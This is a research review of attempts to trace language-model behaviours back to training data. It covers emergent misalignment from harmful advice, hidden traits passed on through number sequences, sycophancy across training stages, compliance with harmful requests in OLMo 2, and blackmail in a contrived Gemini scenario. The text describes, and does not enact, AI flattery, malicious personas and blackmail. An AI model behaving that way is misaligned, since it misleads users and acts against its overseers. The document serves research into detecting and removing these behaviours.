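A correction for pairs fails when any ten of 100 examples are enough to produce the behaviour, because removing two of them, or even 90, changes nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a datamodel whose predictions can depend on many examples at once. Once fitted, it can estimate Shapley values and the effect of removing several examples together. Like other datamodels, it needs the results of many training runs.

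Investigators also have to decide which groups to score. OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs form about 72 billion groups of two, before counting any larger groups. Investigators therefore group examples by source, topic or internal features, as Kowal and colleagues did. Grouping by similarity suits redundancy, since duplicates resemble each other, but it could easily separate the two administrator examples, which need not share a word. Attribution thus remains possible in principle despite redundancy and interaction, but only if investigators can find the right groups.

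The group of training examples responsible for a behaviour may also be very large. If each example contributes only a little, no small subset accounts for the behaviour. Such diffuse causes may be why filtering has worked poorly against sycophancy and other broad assistant habits.

### What fine-tuning brings out

Two causes that work only together can come from different stages of training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice might make a model malicious only because pretraining had already taught it what a malicious character is like. Removing either cause would then prevent the misalignment. A search confined to the fine-tuning data would attribute the misalignment entirely to the bad advice, whereas Shapley values would attribute half to each stage.

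There is good evidence that something of this kind happens in emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models and tried to find out where they came from.

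Researchers fine-tuned language models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on sound advice in the same field. The harmful advice made 17–35% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the sound advice. They then used sparse autoencoders to select features that were more active after the harmful training, and added these features to the models trained on sound advice. About a fifth of the selected features made those models misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The models could therefore represent a malicious character without any harmful fine-tuning, and activating that representation was enough to change their behaviour.

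To see what text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. Many of the top documents described villains, coercive control or vigilante violence. Features for sarcasm or for evading restrictions responded to style rather than subject. For some of these, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, so sorting the corpus by topic would not have isolated those documents.

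The researchers then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. For three features, they selected 1,000 strongly activating documents, wrote a matching user prompt for each, and fine-tuned a model to answer with the cleaned-up document. The models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent in 32% of its answers.

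The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote a new prompt and answer using each document only as inspiration. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these synthetic pairs made 10.4% of its answers misaligned, while most of its answers remained coherent. Pairs inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers under the same settings, so the content of the selected documents contributed to the effect. Pairs derived from one model's features also caused misalignment in another model.

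It is unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked because they looked like an assistant's answers or because a language model had written them. Zhang and colleagues found earlier that human-written chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, which favours the first explanation because those texts were real answers to questions. They also found signs that a model's alignment after narrow fine-tuning was related to its alignment beforehand, and to how similar its activations were on the training and test prompts.

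None of this shows which documents taught the models their malicious characters. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational, because a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to form it. They also searched an open corpus as a stand-in, since the developers of these models have not published their pretraining data. The fine-tuning result does not rule out the documents as a cause either, because learning to recite a villain's story as an answer is different from being trained on thousands of such stories during pretraining. A direct test would pretrain a model without those stories, which was beyond the researchers' budget. Still, the obstacles here are cost and access to data, so an investigator with the data and enough computing power could extend attribution to pretraining.

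### Sycophancy from stage to stage

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. A popular explanation is that people prefer agreeable answers, so preference training teaches models to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy after each training stage in three models with published checkpoints.

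They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, with 50% being neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether its advice validates users, avoids being direct and accepts their assumptions. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
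|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
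| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

"Sycophancy" appears to cover several behaviours that increase at different stages of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase on ELEPHANT. On SycEval, the pretrained models were the most easily swayed, and all three models scored lower after supervised fine-tuning than after pretraining. In SmolLM3, however, midtraining had already cut the rate to 24.5%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%. For Olmo 3, the largest increase on the Perez test came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

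These measurements show when the behaviour was present, which is weaker evidence about what caused it. Training stages can be redundant, just as examples can. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a model sycophantic, preference training may add little, even though it might have made the model sycophantic on its own. To test this, someone would have to remove the sycophantic material from the fine-tuning data and then run the preference stage again.

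Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a concept direction for sycophancy. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores, but the fine-tuning stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples and included the four highest-scoring datasets for each model. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it assumes that a model learns equally from examples with equal scores. The top datasets also tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. In all three models' preference data, the accepted responses scored higher than the rejected ones, and preference training reinforces that difference.

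*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the preferences themselves. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 points in the Community Alignment dataset. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user's claim was true, but it was also 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims.

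Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation is too broad. But a diffuse cause would also appear as a slight lean across tens of thousands of comparisons, and they did not train a model on the data to see what it would learn.

They did find two influences that no ranking of training examples would reveal. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a language model as the grader. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and for each value gave the grader a rubric that either emphasised or suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the suppressing ones, and it was higher with the emphasising rubric for all 20 values. The rubric caused this difference, and it was not a training example. In the other experiment, they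 put a short profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, without any training.

A behaviour can also originate outside a model's own training. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues studied, and some of the sycophancy may have come from those models, which had already been through preference training.

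### Traits that the text does not show

A model can pass on a trait to another model through outputs unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who reported the experiment in which filtered number sequences made a model misaligned, named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student also developed a preference for owls. In a version with cats, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the training data consisted of sequences such as "845, 778, 982", and the student's replies included "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

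The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same parameters. A simplified calculation shows why that helps. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the table of how each output changes with each parameter. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, moves the student's parameters by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is:

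Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's parameters differ from the student's partly because of a preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can pass on that preference too. The argument fails if the two models started from unrelated parameters, because Δ is then large and J differs between them.

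Blank and colleagues found that much of the transfer in two open models depended on a single direction in the activations. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations along this direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers produced a similar shift in the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They argue that transfer between different models fails because the models represent concepts differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that transfer requires the teacher and student to share starting parameters.

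That condition turned out to be too strict. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it even with numbers. They trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

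| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting parameters make transfer much stronger but are not necessary. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of add-on parameters, or an optimiser such as Adam, which Blank and colleagues had thought essential. However, much of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models required training for so long that the student's general language ability suffered.

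One test of what carries the signal replaced every number in the data with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher started a sequence with each number. These artificial sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A shift in frequencies is a property of the whole dataset and can't be seen in any single sequence. Someone with comparable numbers from an unbiased model could notice the shift, but would not learn from it which animal the teacher preferred.

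In another experiment, the student wrote the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token, so there was no teacher-written text for an investigator to read. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

This rules out any selection method that relies on reading the examples, whether by a person, a word search or an LLM judge. A gradient method could still work in principle because it measures how an example changes the parameters, but this is difficult because each example changes them very little.

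Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* by adding a trait to the teacher as a known direction. When trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token, the student recovered the direction almost exactly from 500 sequences. It recovered the direction much less accurately when trained only on the numbers the teacher produced, even with tens of thousands of sequences. A small dataset therefore contains enough information about the trait, but the random choice of each number adds noise that obscures it.

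As a rough illustration, suppose that each sequence pushes the student towards or away from the trait at random, with an average push of just 0.02 towards it and a standard deviation of 1. About 51% of the sequences then push towards the trait. Over 100 sequences, the average pushes add up to 2, much less than the random variation of about 10. Over 10,000 sequences, they add up to 200, twice the random variation of 100. Removing the sequences with the strongest pushes towards the trait could prevent the transfer, but those sequences would rank highest mostly by chance, and an unbiased teacher would have produced nearly as many like them.

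In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of filtering with three models and three animals per model. They ranked number sequences by influence, retrained on different parts of the ranking, and asked each student for its favourite animal. With EK-FAC, the clearest result was for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the top 30% of the sequences produced the full effect, while students trained only on low-ranked sequences chose dogs less often than the original model did. This fits the idea that some sequences strengthen the preference and others weaken it. The separation between high- and low-ranked sequences was weaker for elephants, and in Olmo 3 7B the rankings of whole sequences were close to useless for every animal except dogs.

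Ranking single tokens worked better. For Qwen's preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the entire dataset, so a small responsible set existed, but it was scattered over many sequences. Divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would produce different numbers, gave the best signal overall. Finding them requires access to such teachers, which an investigator may not have. EK-FAC was the most consistent attribution method for tokens, but for reasons the researchers could not explain, it sometimes gave strongly negative scores to tokens that promoted the preference about as much as the highest-scoring ones.

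Both approaches also require the investigator to know what trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid this requirement by attributing the trait to everything one teacher wrote rather than to particular examples. They fine-tune copies of the same model on several datasets from that teacher, each for a different task, and record each copy's parameter update. The trait should appear about equally in every update, whereas a skill such as coding should matter more for some tasks than for others. They estimate the trait direction as proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average update and S describes how the updates vary around it.

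For example, suppose a skill contributes 10 on average with a variance of 100, and the trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.1 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait now dominates even though its average contribution is smaller.

On seven tasks, the method recovered the teacher's animal preference without any information about it. Exaggerating the estimated direction made the model mention the animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. However, the method always returns a direction, so a person has to check whether it represents a trait. The method also depends on the trait being about equally strong in every dataset, which might not be true of a harmful behaviour that a teacher shows only in certain contexts.

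## What happens when the top-ranked examples are removed and the model is retrained?

Many of the retraining tests described so far used behaviour that researchers had planted, or simple targets such as points of grammar. In 2026, three teams ran the same kind of test on behaviour that had arisen by itself in the Olmo models. One team removed most of a harmful behaviour, another deleted twice as many examples with no effect, and the third could filter out only one of the seven behaviours it tried.

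### Compliance with harmful requests

When harmful requests carried a formatting instruction, OLMo 2 7B complied with some much more often than others. In one example from Xiao and Aranguri, the model wrote a message spreading false information about a competitor in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

Their probe compares this change in behaviour with the difference between the two responses in each preference pair. Let ā(p, r) stand for the average activations over a response r to a prompt p, at one layer. If the model answered r₀ before preference training and r₁ after it, and a training pair d has accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the two vectors and their cosine are:

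v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻)

score(d) = (v_behaviour · v_d) / (|v_behaviour| |v_d|)

A score near −1 means the pair opposes the change. All activations come from the checkpoint before preference training, which can process even responses it did not generate.

Xiao and Aranguri chose the 150 prompts used to compute the averaged vector from 8,000 harmful requests that another model wrote. A request qualified only if the later checkpoint gave harmful responses when the instruction was present, and if the responses were harmless in every other combination of checkpoint and prompt.

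As a check, they added the vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but barely rose on those without one. The vector therefore seems to partly capture the behaviour's dependence on the instruction, which a fast method must do to trace conditional behaviour. But the instruction may have already brought the model closer to complying, so that a general push towards harm had a visible effect only on requests that included it.

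Xiao and Aranguri then changed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the preference training, and tested each new model on 120 real users' requests of this type. Without any changes, 7.63% of responses were harmful. The table shows the percentage after removing pairs or swapping their accepted and rejected responses:

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
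|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

A model retrained without the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, showed 57% less harmful behaviour than one retrained without 30,000 random pairs. With only 3,000 pairs removed, less than 1% of the data, LESS and the judge did better than the probe, and each roughly halved the harmful behaviour.

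The best ranking is harder to identify. LESS did much worse with 30,000 removals than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs unlike the target. Swapping the extra 18,000 pairs instead of deleting them hardly changed the result, although it should have done more damage if those pairs had been protecting the model. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain the decline. The published margins of error, about 0.2 to 0.5 points, cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

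In one of the top-ranked pairs, a user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response was the poem, and the rejected one said that mocking people's looks is disrespectful. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal. Anyone reading the top pairs could see what they would teach, which helps to explain why a judge that read only the text did almost as well as the probe.

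### Swapping the labels

The top pairs looked mislabelled, so swapping their responses was a natural correction. Swapping reverses a pair's effect on the model instead of just removing it, as deletion does. Swapping the probe's top 30,000 pairs gave the lowest rate in the table, 1.66%, which is a third of the rate after random swaps.

Random swaps also lowered the rate, probably by partly undoing the preference training. That training had raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 53.8% to 72.5%, and randomly swapping 30,000 pairs lowered it to 68.5%. The training had also cut refusals of safe requests from 14.4% to 6.8%, and the random swaps raised them to 10.8%. Swapping the pairs that the probe chose had about the same side effects. Removing those pairs instead left the mathematics score unchanged and raised refusals of safe requests only slightly.

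Swapping the probe's top 12,000 pairs left 6.33% of responses harmful, more than random swaps did. Xiao and Aranguri think the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise, but the result remains odd because swapping LESS's top 12,000 pairs worked very well.

### Removing whole sources

Twenty language models wrote the responses in OLMo 2's preference data. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri found the four models with the largest share of their accepted responses among the top 3,000 pairs. They then deleted every pair in which any of those four had written either response. The "closest match" ranking in the table below comes from a variant of the probe that compares each training pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest cosine similarity.

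| Ranking | Source models removed | Their share of accepted responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match | InternLM-2.5 (20B, 7B), Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o | 24% | 1.17% |
| Probe | InternLM-2.5 (20B, 7B), Gemma-2 (27B, 9B) | 26% | 2.33% |
| LLM judge | Yi-6B, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B, MPT-7B | 8% | 3.03% |
| LESS | InternLM-2.5 (7B, 1.8B), Yi (34B, 6B) | 13% | 3.28% |

The best result, 1.17%, is lower than any result from choosing individual pairs, and the model's mathematics score did not fall. But this intervention removed far more data. The best result came from deleting pairs that contained responses by four models. Those models had written about 93,000 of the accepted responses, and the deletions also included pairs in which they had written the rejected response.

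It is also hard to tell from the table which models were responsible. The judge and the probe selected entirely different sources, yet removing either set cut the behaviour by more than half. Many of the 20 models may have contributed, or removing any four might have helped. Xiao and Aranguri did not report removing four models at random, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations. The over-representation was also modest. The most suspect model, InternLM-2.5-20B, had 1.87% of its accepted responses in the probe's top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79%.

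Removing a source still has a practical advantage, because developers usually know which model wrote each response and so don't have to work out which examples to group together.

### Sycophancy that survived filtering

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied probe-based attribution to Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer, then challenged each correct answer with objections such as "Are you sure?" They scored the model by the percentage of correct answers it changed to wrong ones, averaged over 11 objections.

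Preference training raised the rate at which Olmo 3 gave in to vague objections from 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.6%, and the rate was 33.0% in the final model. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after it. Yang and colleagues had found rises of only two to four points at the preference stage for the same model, and the wording of the challenge may explain part of the difference.

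The researchers ranked about 260,000 preference pairs and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring, but sycophancy did not fall. Their behaviour vector differed slightly from the original because they took the activations for the later response from the later checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri had tested that version on OLMo 2 and found it weaker. Adding it to the activations raised compliance to 19%, compared with 29% for the original vector. A weaker vector might have made the ranking worse.

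A better ranking would probably not have helped much, though. Almost half of the pairs came from a procedure in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Blank and colleagues trained new models on random samples of these pairs:

| Pairs in the sample | Answers changed to a wrong one |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
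| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

This half contains about 125,000 pairs. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had come from it, about 65,000 would have remained, enough to produce a rate near 30% according to the table. Filtering could have worked only if a minority of the pairs had caused most of the effect.

The researchers looked for such a minority with a second method, logit-linear selection. It scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the model's probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made models less than three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, and with Olmo's own training settings there was no difference. The method did select sycophantic subsets from an older preference dataset, so it can work when such subsets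 exist.

### How neutral pairs could teach sycophancy

Reading the data gives no hint of the cause. Only 4% of the pairs contain multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects the model on a fact in just 11 pairs. The model does not abandon a right answer in any of those 11.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the user's position. About 6% of both accepted and rejected responses did. When a user assumed something false and only one of the two responses went along with it, that response was accepted 10.6% of the time, so on the surface, the data trains models to correct users.

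Blank and colleagues trace the sycophancy to the two models that wrote the responses. Suppose that model C writes every accepted response and model R every rejected one. The reward that best explains these labels for any response y is then:

reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This is the logarithm of how much more likely C is than R to write y. It applies to any text, including replies to objections that are not in the data. If C gives in more often than R, giving in earns a positive reward. An experiment is needed to determine whether a student model trained only on ordinary prompts learns the reward for these other situations.

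Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%. A student trained only on pairs of their responses gave in to 38%, far more than Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained to prefer. When the researchers swapped all the labels, the student gave in to only 0.6%. These results are consistent with the student learning the difference between the two teachers rather than copying the better one. Training only on the accepted responses produced less than half of the increase seen in Olmo 3. Six other preference methods produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

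Across 15 new pairings of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate quite well (R² = 0.76). But not every pairing fits:

| Wrote accepted responses | Gives in | Wrote rejected responses | Gives in | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |
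| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |

In the second row, the accepted responses came from the less sycophantic teacher, yet the student's rate doubled from 12.5%. A simpler rule is that students become more sycophantic when the larger model writes the accepted responses. Each rule correctly predicts whether the student's rate rises or falls in 14 of the 16 pairings, counting the original one among the 16. The two OLMo 2 pairings are the best evidence for the researchers' account, because the smaller model was more sycophantic in both and the student's rate changed as their account predicts. But those changes were small, so the teacher's size or writing quality may still be part of the cause.

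The experiments do establish that it matters which models write the responses. Tülu 3 8B became slightly less sycophantic during its own preference training, falling from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the two Qwen models wrote new responses to the same prompts, training on those responses raised the rate to 27.0%. The useful explanation here is how the data was produced, which no list of examples would have revealed.

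### Seven assistant habits

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses, so this mechanism cannot operate there. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee report that filtering still worked poorly in that setting.

The team fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the original data, updating only a small set of add-on parameters. They studied seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

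- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Four methods were used to rank the training examples. The first used influence scores from EK-FAC. The second used a probe that separated synthetic responses that strongly showed the behaviour from responses that did not. The third compared the shift in the model's activations after fine-tuning on each training example with the shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The fourth used an LLM judge.

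Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples and retraining was no better than removing 10% at random, except for refusal. Removing 25% gave much the same result. The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model in that case had learned little from fine-tuning and resembled the midtrained model on every other behaviour too.

The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or about 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet when the team removed 2,500 examples at a time, the retrained model used the phrase as often as before.

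Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Coding problems rarely call for a political opinion or for comfort, so direct examples were not necessary. Refusal increased only when the coding data also included the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for it. Refusal is the best-supported attribution in the study, since removing those examples had also weakened the behaviour.

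In another test, they stripped every bold marker from the training text. The retrained model used bold in just as many responses.

### Were the attribution methods working?

A negative result like this could mean only that the rankings were bad. To find out, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

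| Ranking | Harmful examples removed | Harmful share of what remained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0% |

Removing the examples ranked highest by the probe and the judge clearly reduced the unsafe behaviour. EK-FAC hardly beat random removal, even though it removed more harmful examples than the activation method did. Finding more of the planted examples again did not lead to a larger change in behaviour, though here the influence method did worse. The results appear to come from one training run per method, so a second run might change the order.

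The control was also much easier than the main experiment. The harmful examples made up half of the data, came from one recognisable source, and were exactly equal in number to the examples removed. Success here rules out a basic mistake in the methods, but it does not show that the methods could find 2,500 examples that each make a model slightly more likely to present both sides.

The judge's instructions may have put it at a disadvantage. For every behaviour, it had to ignore an example's topic and look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. These signs might be relevant to validating feelings, but they have little to do with bold text. The other three methods also failed, though they did not have this problem.

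### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. Almost every fine-tuning example might teach these behaviours a little. Alternatively, the midtrained model might already associate the behaviours with being an assistant, so that any training in answering questions brings them out together.

They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. The midtrained model often went off task and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. For some behaviours the difference disappeared, but a sizeable gap remained for formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that were weakest after training on code.

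One reader of the post thought its title was too broad, and the researchers agreed that their results don't show whether filtering pretraining data would work. Another pointed out that much of Olmo 3's midtraining data resembles its fine-tuning data, which would make the behaviours hard to remove by filtering only the fine-tuning data. The researchers had already tried to address this by starting from a checkpoint without midtraining and fine-tuning it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the examples. This supports the idea that earlier training contributed to the failures, but they tested only two behaviours this way.

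A third reader had studied a related effect, in which a preference, such as one for Catholicism, persists even after every suspicious example is removed. That reader proposed that the features that bring out a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret. The authors suspected that subtle meaning explained the effect instead, and thought an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document leaned slightly Catholic. If they are right, a filter that could detect such meaning would catch more of these examples.

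The most damaging objection came from a reader who made a quick attempt to replicate the bold-text test and warned that the replication might contain errors. The reader found that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the habit, and understood the original test to have changed only the coding examples. This finding would undermine the test as evidence against editing the data. Using a standard chat format, the reader also found bold text in 69% of the midtrained model's responses, compared with 29% in the original study, which would support the claim that the habit existed before fine-tuning.

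### Blackmail and confused dates in Gemini

Google DeepMind had reported a similar puzzle in June 2026, shortly before Rosser and Lee published. It had found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it cautioned against extending this to other models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes its attempt to trace three of these properties: blackmail in a contrived scenario, refusal to believe that the year was 2026, and negative emotion after repeated criticism.

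The team changed which models wrote the responses instead of removing examples. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of responses to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, wrote one set, and the others came from Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, and the two models that had written Olmo's original data.

Blackmail and confusion about dates persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the other models had. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have caused the difference. Negative emotion depended on the prompts and hardly at all on which model had written the responses.

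The team then narrowed the cause to a small share of the 10,000 prompts. For 734 of them, a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion about dates, and doing the reverse removed it. The same held for blackmail with the 540 prompts for which a response involved role-play. These look like the small sets of responsible examples that attribution is meant to find.

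Yet dropping those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on either behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests that without the direct examples, the model still learns the behaviours by generalising from Gemini's other responses. Olmo's responses to the same prompts prevent this because they show the model a different way to behave. A retraining test that only deletes examples could therefore miss a set that was sufficient to cause the behaviour, and rewriting the responses might remove the behaviour when deleting the examples does not.

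Blackmail had more than one sufficient cause. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request also increased blackmail. The team thinks Gemini's general readiness to role-play is responsible. That is plausible for a fictional scenario, but then the result may not apply to an agent that believes its situation is real.

The post describes these results as preliminary. It treats them as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. However, Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models that shared no starting parameters, which weakens that argument.

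Anthropic's researchers, studying blackmail in Claude, favoured a different explanation, that a gap in safety training allowed behaviour learned in pretraining to persist. The two explanations are compatible. In both cases the developers reduced the behaviour by training on better responses, without having to identify individual harmful examples.

### What separates the traceable cases?

The effects of removal do not seem to depend only on whether a reader can see the behaviour in single examples. The behaviour was visible in the harmful pairs in OLMo 2 and the risky financial advice, but the sycophancy in Olmo 3 was not. The phrase "your feelings are valid" is also visible, yet removing the few examples that contain it made no difference.

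A better predictor is whether the rest of the data would produce the behaviour anyway:

| Behaviour | Visible in single examples? | Appears after training on other data? | Effect of removing the top-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from financial advice | Yes | No | Fell from 18.72% to 0% |
| Refusal in Olmo 3 | Yes | No | Larger than random removal |
| Compliance in OLMo 2 | Yes | Not tested directly | Fell from 7.63% to 2.86% |
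| Validating feelings in Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes, but weaker | No better than random |
| Sycophancy in Olmo 3 | No | Yes | None |

Removing the top-ranked examples can't help if another cause of the behaviour remains. This is almost a truism, but it is useful because investigators can check for another cause before they rank anything. They can train a model on data that should have nothing to do with the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems, or on random samples of different sizes, as Blank and colleagues did. If the behaviour appears, there is probably no short list of responsible examples, and the cause may lie in an earlier training stage or in whoever wrote the data.

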